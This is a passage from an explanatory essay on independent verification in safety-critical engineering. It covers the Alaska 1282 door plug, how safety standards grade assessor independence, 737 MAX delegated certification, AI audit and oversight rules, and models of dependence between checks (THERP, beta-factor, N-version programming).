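One reasonable argument for the workplace rule is that the person checking is also the person who will be hurt if the check is wrong, and so has a strong incentive to do it properly. Another is that the evidence can be very direct. Under Keene State College's instructions for contractors who service its generators, for example, the authorised employee must operate the push button or other normal controls, or test in some other way that the machine won't run. If the mechanic has locked the wrong breaker, the machine may start,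 which would make the mistake obvious no matter who pressed the button.

That test can still mislead. A machine with a live power supply may fail to start because its start button is broken or because it is waiting for a signal from elsewhere. The college's instructions for checking voltage therefore begin by checking that the test equipment works. A successful test also doesn't show the state of the rest of the plant. Pump A may be dead, but someone may have mistakenly isolated pump B as well. In a nuclear facility, that error could harm people other than the mechanic, so the mechanic's personal incentive is a weaker safeguard.

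Group work complicates the workplace rule, because one person may isolate a machine on behalf of several others. An OSHA interpretation holds that authorised employees in a group lockout must have the opportunity to verify the isolation. Each worker can then check the protection their own safety depends on, and checks by workers who didn't place the locks are somewhat independent.

The Department of Energy's 2026 order now includes both approaches. For lockout, it requires sites to comply with the federal workplace rules. It separately directs operators to decide which situations require independent verification, but it doesn't list lockout among them. A site that wants the second check described in the guide has to write it into its own procedures.

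### The door plug on Alaska Airlines flight 1282

All of these methods depend on somebody knowing that a check is due. On 5 January 2024, a Boeing 737-9 operated by Alaska Airlines lost part of its fuselage about six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon, because nobody had told Boeing's inspectors that an inspection was needed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report on the accident, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, in 2025.

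The part was a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fills an opening for an exit door. Twelve fittings on the plug press against stops on the frame and keep it from moving outwards. The plug can come off only if it first slides upwards past the stops, and four bolts prevent that. All four were missing when the aircraft left the factory. The plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over earlier flights, then came free at about 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

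The bolts had been in place when the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Workers for Spirit AeroSystems, which supplied the fuselage, had to replace the rivets. Only Boeing staff could open the plug to give them access, and they had to remove the four bolts to do so.

Boeing required anyone who disturbed an installation that inspectors had already accepted to create a removal record in the factory's computer system. The record cancelled the earlier acceptance, listed the steps needed to restore the installation, specified which steps a mechanic or an inspector had to sign, and required a final quality sign-off. The process therefore included an independent inspection of the bolts, but only if someone first recorded that the plug had been opened.

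Staff knew a removal record might be necessary. According to an entry in the factory's communication log on 17 September, "a removal needs to [be] written first" if the job required one. The next morning, another entry recorded the door manager's report that a mechanic was opening the door, but nobody created a removal record. The one employee with substantial experience of opening these plugs was on leave that day and the next, and none of the door team on duty had ever opened one. Nobody who spoke to investigators said they knew who had opened the plug.

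Someone closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when no member of the door team was on duty. A photograph from about 6.39 pm shows it shut, with bolts missing from the three visible positions. Workers then covered the plug with the cabin's interior panels.

On 20 September, a Boeing quality inspector gave the final sign-off to the work plan that included the rivet repair. She later explained that she confirmed every step connected with the rivets had a signature, but did not look at the aircraft. Because there was no removal record, the plan contained no step for the bolts, so no signature was missing.

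She was independent in two respects, because she had not opened the plug herself and she worked in quality assurance rather than production. But all her information came from records that depended on the production staff, and whoever opened the plug effectively decided whether it would be inspected. This resembles the earlier example of a verifier who relies on an inaccurate log, except that here the log also determined whether anyone would check.

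As a separate safeguard, staff who postponed part of a job were supposed to mark the affected steps so that someone would repeat them later. They did not do this correctly for the inspection around the plug. None of the inspection steps mentioned the four bolts, but repeating them would have meant checking the area again for defects, including open holes. The NTSB concluded that this might have given staff a chance to notice the missing bolts.

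The removal procedure was hard to use. It was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other instructions, and contained more exceptions than guidance on when a record was necessary. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023, and it had been involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues since 2018, some of which concerned missing removal records. Investigators found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight staff needed to follow the process. They also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration for failing to make sure that Boeing fixed it.

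It is difficult to tell how often the procedure failed. A review of Boeing's records found 62 documented occasions since 2018 when staff had opened or removed a door plug, and every one had a removal record. But a records search can't find openings that nobody documented. Physical inspections after the accident provide better evidence: airlines checked the plugs on 169 other 737-9s and found all the retaining bolts installed. This suggests that aircraft rarely left the factory without the bolts, although it doesn't show how often staff refitted the bolts but skipped the record.

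Boeing has since revised the procedure and allowed only people with additional training to create a removal record. This should improve the records people create, but it does little to stop someone from opening a plug without creating one. The inspector who signed off the work described a better safeguard. She told investigators that when the rivet repair order was first created, a quality inspector should have decided whether the repair required a removal and confirmed that the record was attached. The mechanic would then no longer have decided whether the work needed an inspection.

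A change in November 2024 went further by adding a bolt inspection for both plugs to the build instructions for every new aircraft that has them. The inspection now takes place whether or not anyone has reported opening a plug. Boeing and Spirit also designed lanyards that leave removed bolts hanging in plain view, and extra retaining devices that must be engaged before workers can fit the interior panels. In May 2025 the design was still awaiting certification, and Boeing expected to start installing it on new aircraft in 2026.

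## Choosing how independent the assessor must be

Checks on valves, tags and bolts establish the state of the equipment on a given day. An operator could confirm every morning for ten years that pump B's valves are open and never learn that the software meant to start the pump has a fault. Before the equipment enters service, an independent assessor also has to judge whether the evidence for its design is good enough. If the assessor misses a design fault, the mistake can last much longer than a misread label, because the fault stays in every copy of the system until someone finds it.

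An assessment can be a safety precondition for starting a whole plant. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, explains that the international standards provide for assessments at five stages of a safety system's life. The one before start-up, or "before the hazards are introduced", is compulsory. The assessor confirms that competent staff have carried out every planned verification, that the system meets its specification and that no safety problem remains unresolved.

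### How the standards grade independence

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It gives each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100, while SIL 4 allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. As the level rises, the assessor must be more independent of the developers, going from an independent person to an independent department and then to an independent organisation. At SIL 2 and SIL 3 the standard accepts either of two grades of independence, and the higher grade suits designs that are novel, complex or unfamiliar to the developer.

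According to a note in the standard, which Omron reproduces for its customers, a company may use its own staff as an "independent organisation" if they are skilled in risk assessment and their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. A small firm, by contrast, may need to hire an outsider even where the standard requires only an independent person.

Intertek (2026) says the grading protects against "self-confirmation bias", and adds that many companies discover gaps in independence late in a project, when the assessors may already be embedded in the delivery work. The problem is real, because an engineer who has spent six months helping to fix a design isn't independent of it, even with a new job title. Intertek does sell assessments, though, so it has an interest in companies booking them early.

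DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades independence by the number of tasks that need it. It sets objectives for the developer, such as checking that the code does what the requirements ask, and marks some as needing independence. According to Ansys, this means that someone who did not produce the item must verify it, though the standard also accepts a software tool that does an equivalent job. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for such software, counts 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, of which 33 need independence. At level B the figures are 69 and 21. Another common count has three fewer independent objectives at every level (30, 18, 5 and 2 for levels A to D). In both counts, level A has only two more objectives than level B but twelve more that need independence, so most of its extra rigour comes from who does the checking.

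ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in road vehicles, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. It has separate grades for the independence of the person checking:

- I0: the check is only recommended, but if it happens, someone other than the author of the work must do it.
- I1: the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
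- I2: the checker must also come from outside the author's team and have a different direct superior.
- I3: the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

The automotive site 42how describes three kinds of check in the 2018 edition: reviews of particular documents, audits of the process, and an overall assessment of functional safety. The assessment must consider the results of the reviews and audits, so an error in an early review can affect the final judgement.

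The standard requires I3 for the review of the hazard analysis even when the risk seems low. This exception is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the ASIL, which determines how independent most later checks must be. Otherwise, a developer who underrated a hazard would also get a less independent reviewer, who would be less likely to notice the mistake.

For railway signalling, EN 50129 concentrates on reporting lines. It distinguishes the verifier, who checks that each phase of development met its requirements, from the validator, who judges whether the finished system is fit for its intended use. The 2018 text, as published by the Dutch standards body NEN (2018), forbids the designer to be the verifier or validator at any safety integrity level (SIL). One person may be both verifier and validator, but another competent person must then review the results. At SIL 3 and SIL 4,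 the validator may not report to the project manager. The independent safety assessor may work for the supplier but must be outside the project team and may never report to the project manager.

The table compares the four schemes. Its columns run from each standard's lowest risk level to its highest, but levels in the same column are not equivalent.

| Standard | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
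|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (2010), assessment | SIL 1: person | SIL 2: person, preferably department | SIL 3: department, preferably organisation | SIL 4: organisation |
| DO-178C, objectives needing independence (Rapita Systems' count) | Level D: 5 of 26 | Level C: 8 of 62 | Level B: 21 of 69 | Level A: 33 of 71 |
| ISO 26262 (2018), overall assessment | ASIL A: no requirement | ASIL B: I0 | ASIL C: I2 | ASIL D: I3 |
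| EN 50129 (2018), project roles | SIL 1: designer may not verify or validate; assessor outside the team | SIL 2: same as SIL 1 | SIL 3: validator also may not report to the project manager | SIL 4: same as SIL 3 |

Three of these standards are changing. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 is still the published one, but IEC (2026) lists a third edition of Part 1 as in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds an annex on levels of independence, with separate tables for verification, for validation, and for audit and assessment. Companies should therefore expect explicit minimum grades for the earlier checks as well as the final one.

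A new edition of EN 50129 replaced the 2018 text in May 2026. The significant changes listed in BSI's British version, *BS EN 50129:2026* (2026), do not include independence, so the railway row probably still holds. The old British edition remains available until its withdrawal on 31 May 2029. ISO marks at least one part of its 2018 vehicle standard, ISO (2018), as due for revision. DO-178C remains the accepted route in Europe, where EASA recognises it as a means of compliance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* and expects applicants to satisfy every objective for their software's level.

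All four standards can accept an assessor employed by the developer, even at the highest level. The 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026) defines independence of roles as "freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity". Read literally, this would rule out most colleagues. But a project would have had to follow the detailed rules in the 2018 edition, which are much looser.

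### Conditions that come with an approval

An assessor's approval also depends on how people later use the system. A signalling controller may be safe only if the railway installs it where the temperature stays below a certain limit, or tests a relay every year. EN 50129 calls these requirements safety-related application conditions. The supplier must link each one to at least one hazard, name its recipient and, if it matters during use, pass it on to the operator or maintainer.

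The standard suggests giving an example of how the recipient could verify each condition, by test, inspection or a document. It also warns about conditions that people believe they have applied but haven't. An assessor working in an office months earlier can't prevent that mistake. Somebody at the railway has to confirm the temperature or the relay test, which is the same kind of check that operators make on valves.

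### The nuclear rules and the dispute of 2008

US commercial nuclear plants follow an older and simpler approach. Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the quality assurance rules for their safety-related equipment. It requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design by reviewing it, calculating the result by another method or running a suitable test. The verifiers "may be from the same organization" as the designer. Inspectors are also barred from inspecting their own work.

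The appendix puts more weight on authority and doesn't divide these rules into grades. Quality assurance staff must have enough organisational freedom to identify problems and make sure someone solves them, including enough independence from cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. An inspector who sits next to the person being checked can satisfy the rule if the inspector's manager doesn't lose a bonus when the work stops.

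In 2008 the Department of Energy debated whether a similar arrangement was enough for its nuclear sites. These sites rely on "safety basis controls", the equipment, limits and procedures that their safety analyses assume are in place. That February, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal body that oversees safety at the department's defence sites, recommended requiring independent validation that these controls were in place. It also wanted the department to consider repeating the validation regularly, in case equipment, procedures or training had degraded.

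The Department of Energy (2008) replied in July that its existing rules rightly made contractors responsible for putting the controls in place and validating them. Its oversight order did not explicitly require validation of the controls, but its site offices evaluated them. The department promised guidance the following year but no new requirement.

The report attached to that reply supports the Board's case more than the letter does. Reviews before a facility started up were "not required" to validate every control. They checked a selection to judge whether the contractor's own process was working. Neither headquarters guidance nor site procedures defined how broad, deep or frequent reviews by the department's on-site safety system specialists should be. The report also found that oversight needed to improve when a contractor changed the controls without triggering a formal start-up review.

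Sampling is a reasonable way to test a process, and it leaves the contractor clearly responsible. But it can miss a control that nobody installed, just as a sample of Boeing's removal records would have missed the undocumented door-plug opening. The department said that its resident overseers had "proven to work well", but gave no figures for what they had caught or missed. The Board had the better argument on recurring checks, because a start-up review can't detect something that degrades three years later.

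The two sides also understood independence differently. The department's guide at the time based it on whether an individual was free of bias, "rather than on organizational affiliation". Freedom from bias is the right goal, but nobody can inspect a person's bias. An auditor can at least look up the person's affiliation, although it is a crude substitute.

### Insiders, outsiders and who pays

The main objection to outside assessors is that they know the system less well than its developers do. They may spend two weeks on a design that its engineers have worked on for five years, and they see mostly what the developer shows them. They also often depend on the developer for their fees, so an assessor who fails too many clients may lose business.

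Insiders have the knowledge to assess a system, but they also share the developers' assumptions, managers and deadlines. If everyone in a company believes that pilots will respond to a fault within a few seconds, an internal reviewer will probably check the calculation that uses this figure without questioning the figure itself.

A made-up example shows how these weaknesses interact. Suppose a design has 1,000 errors, of which 800 are ordinary mistakes and 200 come from assumptions that everyone in the company shares. An insider finds 90 per cent of the ordinary errors but only 10 per cent of the shared ones. An outsider, who knows less, finds 60 per cent of each. A single insider then finds 740 errors and a single outsider 600, so the objection is correct if there is only one check. With two checks, and assuming that each reviewer's misses are otherwise unrelated, the errors left over are:

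- two insiders: 170, of which 162 come from shared assumptions;
- two outsiders: 160;
- an insider and then an outsider: 104.

The outsider is most useful after the insiders have finished, because most of the remaining errors are then of the kind that insiders miss. This supports using both, and gives little support to the common practice of replacing one with the other. The figures are invented, and an outsider who found only 20 per cent of errors would leave 208 undetected, a worse result than adding a second insider.

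Financial conflicts of interest are harder to fix. The same company can also be both seller and assessor. Yokogawa, for example, makes safety systems and offers to assess those of any make. Its separate assessment staff may well be honest and expert, but their employer earns money from both activities.

An in-house team can have more power than an external assessor if the company sets it up well. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2024), a voluntary guide for the UK nuclear industry, recommends giving such a team written authority to "go anywhere, look at anything", including the work of less independent checkers. The most senior level of the company should endorse this authority and commit enough resources. The team should also be able to raise concerns outside its own management chain. An external assessor with a narrow contract may have none of these powers.

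### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a severe test of the argument for using insiders as assessors. Two crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because it was acting on data from one faulty sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft as safe, but Boeing employees had done much of the work behind that decision.

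US law allows the agency to delegate certification work to a manufacturer. Under an earlier system, the agency appointed individual engineers at the company, who dealt directly with the agency. Under a broader authorisation from 2009, Boeing chose, paid and managed the employees who acted for the agency, and the agency oversaw them as a unit. The unit had around 1,500 members, while the agency office overseeing it had only a few dozen staff.

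Delegation put knowledgeable people where they could learn of safety problems, but they may not always have told the agency. In its September 2020 report on the aircraft, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the agency knew of this test, which an outside engineer might never have learned about, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

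Pressure was one plausible reason. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of the delegates who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The rail standard addresses this kind of arrangement by banning validators from reporting to the project manager.

Some of the agency's own engineers lacked information that Boeing had, as critics of outside assessors would expect. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it much more power to move the tail. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the agency certification documents detailing this change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but important certification engineers, and the people deciding how much training pilots would need, said they did not. A larger outside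 team might not have helped unless Boeing also had a duty to report changes to safety assumptions.

Government employment did not guarantee independence either. The House committee documented cases in which the agency's managers overruled their own technical specialists in Boeing's favour. An assessor who does not work for the developer can still have a manager who values the developer's schedule.

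Congress changed the arrangement in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects for its certification unit, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with their work. It also restricts delegation for critical design features until the FAA has reviewed the assumptions behind them. Boeing's employees still do certification work, so the reform keeps the benefit of their knowledge while reducing the company's control over who does that work.

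### What the rules require for AI

Legal requirements for artificial intelligence are newer and much less uniform. The closest equivalent to requiring a second operator at a nuclear plant is Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, which covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as cameras that match faces in a crowd to a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

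The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026) postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for this category. The organisation that uses the system chooses the two people. Under the Act's preamble, one of them may be the system's operator, and both may work for the same organisation. If both look at the same blurred photograph and match score, they form separate opinions from the same evidence.

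The Act has separate rules for assessing a system before it goes on the market. Developers of most high-risk systems in its list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, assess their own compliance. For biometric systems, a developer that has fully applied the official technical standards may choose between self-assessment and an outside body. A developer that hasn't must use an outside body, which it normally selects itself. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator takes that body's place. The Act also allows exceptions to the two-person rule in some of these fields.

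UL 4600 is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. To follow it, a developer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The developer must also arrange an independent assessment of that case, but the assessor need not come from an outside company. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it in a rule or contract.

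In the United States, Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A duty in state legislation is legally binding, unlike an industry promise, and annual audits suit systems that change every few months better than a single approval would. But a developer could still release several models between audits, so the auditor would need to examine both the latest model and how the company decides on each release. If the developer also hires the auditor, the auditor's fees again come from the company it is checking, and a rule on rotating auditors or on public reporting would matter more than the auditor's formal title.

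The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for something similar, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. According to the Associated Press report "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No public authority can use the accord to impose an auditor on an unwilling company. A company that dismissed a critical auditor might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under the accord.

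OpenAI's proposal, also from September 2026, concerns an earlier decision, whether to continue a frontier training run, which produces a model at the limit of current capability. The proposal is not binding, but it would require a safety case before the run continues. This treats further training as the hazardous action and the safety case as its precondition. The choice of assessor would be crucial, because the people who know the run best are also the ones waiting to restart it.

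Some of the evidence for such a case may come only from continuing the run, since nobody can test a model before it exists. Railways have a similar problem. EN 50129 lets a new signalling system enter service for tests before final approval, although it describes the system's safety as "not fully assured" during that period. The railway and the supplier must agree on the extent and length of the tests, record the restrictions beforehand, and have precautions and monitoring in place for any unresolved hazard. A training run could proceed in the same way, in limited stages with a new decision after each on whether to continue. The railway arrangement works partly because the supplier needs the railway's agreement to the terms of the test.

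## Calculating how much a second check reduces risk

The safety standards rank assessors by independence but do not specify how much each grade reduces risk. Nuclear engineers have tried to calculate such a figure for operators and equipment. A plant's risk assessment needs a probability for each failure that could contribute to an accident, such as two people in a row failing to notice a closed valve.

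### The product rule

Suppose that the operator who lines up pump B leaves its discharge valve closed on 1 job in 100. Suppose also that the verifier, in a test where someone closed valves at random, would miss 1 in 100 of them. If the two failures are independent, the probability that both happen on the same job is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or 1 job in 10,000. On this calculation, the second check makes the job a hundred times safer.

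This product rule is a special case of a general rule, which multiplies the probability that the performer errs by the probability that the verifier misses the error, given that the performer made it. The second probability equals the verifier's miss rate in testing only if valves that operators leave closed by mistake are no harder to check than valves closed at random. Often they are harder, because a faded label or ambiguous drawing that misled the operator can also mislead the verifier.

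Treating two failures as independent can greatly understate the risk. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives the example of two neighbouring valves that an operator must reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets a valve of this type 1 time in 100. Multiplying the probabilities of forgetting each valve gives a failure probability of 0.0001. But if an operator who forgets one valve always forgets the other, the probability is 0.01, a hundred times higher.

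### Five levels of dependence

Most pairs of actions fall between these two extremes. The handbook's method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), divides the range into five levels. N is the probability that the verifier would miss an error if the two people were independent. For each level, the table shows the probability that the verifier misses an error the performer has made, and the probability that both fail when each has an error probability of 0.01.

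| Dependence | Verifier misses, given the performer's error | With N = 0.01 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Even low dependence between the checks makes a joint failure six times as likely as the product rule predicts. At high dependence the second check only halves the risk, and at complete dependence it does not reduce the risk at all.

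*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives a single equation for all five formulas. It can be read as describing a verifier who automatically repeats the performer's failure on some fraction of occasions and checks independently on the rest. That fraction is one twentieth at low dependence, one seventh at moderate dependence and one half at high dependence. The miss rate cannot fall below this fraction, however careful the verifier is.

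Dependence also changes the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. In that example, the verifier missed 5 per cent of false conditions, and checking was the best choice for losses up to 8,320. If the 5 per cent came from a test on random errors, moderate dependence would raise the miss rate to about 19 per cent and lower the limit to about 2,250, assuming the same rate of false blocks. High dependence would lower the limit to about 800.

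### What moves a pair from one level to another

Swain and Guttmann offer guidelines for choosing a level of dependence, but no scoring system. Dependence increases the closer two actions are in time and place, and the more the operator sees them as parts of one task. Between people, it increases the more alike they are in status, training and responsibility. An analyst who can't decide between two levels should use the higher one. Swain and Guttmann consider zero dependence between two people very unusual, and complete dependence somewhat less unusual.

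For pump B, an analyst might choose high dependence for a verifier who stands beside the operator and watches, and moderate or low dependence for one who comes back an hour later and reads the same labels. A different crew that pumps water through the whole line might justify low or even zero dependence. These are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

Dependence also varies with the kind of error. Swain and Guttmann illustrate this with someone preparing a tax return. If the person adds a column of figures from the top down twice, dependence between the two sums is high. Adding from the bottom up the second time lowers it, although a badly written 3 may still look like an 8. If the person waits a day before repeating the sum, the second is essentially independent of the first. But if the instructions on the form are ambiguous, the person will probably interpret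 them the same way the next day, so dependence for that error is still high or complete.

In principle, one error could also make a second less likely. An operator who has just made a mistake may take more care over the next step, and a rival may be keen to find a colleague's error. The handbook leaves this out on the grounds that people at nuclear plants usually cooperate.

### Where the numbers came from

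The formulas rest largely on expert judgement. Swain and Guttmann considered spacing the three middle levels roughly evenly, but even low dependence would then give a miss rate of about 0.25, which they thought was too large a step up from zero. They thought a logarithmic scale was far too optimistic, because two tasks with error probabilities of 0.003 would fail together only 0.00004 of the time at low dependence. They settled on fractions that produced believable answers and called them "interim values".

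The interim equations have been in use for more than four decades. Yang and Park say that analysts still use them unchanged, although nobody ever documented a technical basis for them. Yang and Park have begun to estimate the fractions from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. For eight example pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from about 20 per cent to 100 per cent, all above the handbook's value for moderate dependence.

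This is weak evidence that the handbook is too optimistic. Each estimate comes from 12 to 16 trials, with only one or two in which both actions failed. The examples include only pairs of actions that failed together at least once, and including pairs that never did would have lowered the average. The study also covers successive actions by one operator, who may be more likely to repeat a mistake than a separate verifier. The study does suggest that dependence varies too much for an analyst to assign one level to a whole procedure. Surprisingly, dependence was higher when the two actions involved different kinds of thinking, perhaps because diagnosing a problem and acting on the diagnosis are one continuous task.

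The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a newer method called IDHEAS-DEP. The analyst first looks for a relationship between two failures, then asks how the first failure would change the conditions under which people carry out the second task. This makes the reasons for an estimate easier to examine, but the analyst still has to judge how much the conditions have changed. Swain and Guttmann themselves preferred to use real data on how often checkers catch errors, when it was available.

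### Shared causes in equipment

One wrongly set up instrument can defeat several checks at once. In an example from the handbook, a technician has a 1 in 100 chance of setting up the test equipment wrongly before calibrating three safety devices. If this happens, the first device appears to be out of adjustment, so the technician adjusts it wrongly. When the second also appears to be out, the technician becomes suspicious 90 per cent of the time and rechecks the test equipment. Otherwise, the technician goes on to miscalibrate the third. The probability of miscalibrating all three is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If each device had an independent 1 in 100 chance of error, the probability would be one in a million.

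In a common-cause failure, two or more supposedly separate safeguards fail from one cause. Two sensors may share a power supply, a design fault, a damp room or a maintenance technician. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of having spare equipment.

The simplest way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction of each component's failures, called beta, comes from a shared cause that disables every component in the group. Suppose that two flow sensors on pump B each fail with probability 0.001, and that beta is 10 per cent. The calculation has three steps:

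1. Shared failures have a probability of 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
2. Each sensor fails separately with probability 0.0009, so both do so together with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009, or about 0.0000008.
3. The total probability that both fail is therefore about 0.0001.

If the two sensors were fully independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.000001, so the product rule understates the risk by a factor of about 100. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. In THERP's terms, two sensors with a beta of 10 per cent fall between low and moderate dependence.

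In the beta-factor model, adding a third sensor barely reduces the calculated risk. *Beta Factor Model*, a page by the reliability software maker PTC, explains that the model assumes a common cause makes every component in the group fail. This assumption is crude, since damp might reach only two of three sensors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk-assessment handbook lists the beta-factor model alongside two more detailed ones, which can represent partial failures but need more data.

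Better sensors may also help less than expected. If each failed only 0.0001 of the time and beta stayed at 10 per cent, the pair would fail together about 0.00001 of the time, a tenfold improvement. But beta stays constant only if shared failures fall in the same proportion as the others. If both new sensors still depend on the old power supply, much of the original 0.0001 rate of joint failure will remain.

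### Separately written programs

Two copies of one program share its faults, so in N-version programming, different people write versions of the program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions and compares their answers. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 used a pair of programs to control its slats and flaps, and Swedish railways used pairs for signalling. If the railway's two programs disagreed, the signals turned red. If both programs made the same error, the comparison would not detect it.

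Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple missile-defence system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million simulated cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

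Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Had the programs failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. The researchers rejected independence with 99 per cent confidence, and the gap was far larger than that test required.

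Shared training at one university doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all the same occasions. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer also missed one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people tend to go wrong in the same places. A later paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), also examined programs that failed together because of different faults, which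 can happen when two programmers make unrelated mistakes that affect the same difficult input.

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students strongly criticized the result. They argued that the programs came from a casual classroom process, that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also said that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults and that their own experiments had given better results.

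Knight and Leveson replied in about 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was 0.0007, much lower than in the UCLA experiments that had published a rate. In a later study of six programs, UCLA researchers had counted identical faults but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a larger experiment, led by David Eckhardt of NASA, that used 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to that research group.

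The reply is convincing about independence, because counting identical faults can't show how often programs fail together. The critics could still be right that stricter development would reduce shared failures, but they had no measurements to show it. Both sides relied on fairly short programs written by students, and Knight and Leveson said from the start that their result might not apply to other software.

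Knight and Leveson reported that having three programs vote reduced the average failure rate to 0.00004, about 17 times lower than for a single program. The product rule, applied to the same 27 programs, predicts a rate of about 0.000001, more than 600 times lower than for a single program. An engineer who trusted that prediction would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

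Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when the required reliability is extremely high, testing can't justify assuming that separately written versions of a program fail independently. For critical aircraft systems, regulators look for no more than about one failure in a billion hours, or roughly 114,000 years. Language models have reduced the cost of writing several versions, which used to be another obstacle. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed experiments with the method, although separate models can share errors too.

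### Where extra effort helps most

The same calculations can show what to improve. The table gives the number of errors that would get past every check in 100,000 jobs. The starting case is two people who each have an error probability of 0.01. The more careful verifier is one-tenth as likely to miss an error when working independently. The last column lowers the dependence between the original two people by one level.

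| Dependence | Two people | More careful verifier | Third person, influenced only by the second | Third person, affected by the same cause | One level less dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Low | 60 | 51 | 4 | 50 | 10 |
| Moderate | 151 | 144 | 23 | 143 | 60 |
| High | 505 | 501 | 255 | 500 | 151 |
| Complete | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 505 |

A more careful verifier reduces risk a lot at zero dependence but makes almost no difference at high dependence. For example, more training for the verifier won't help much if a wrong label misleads both checkers.

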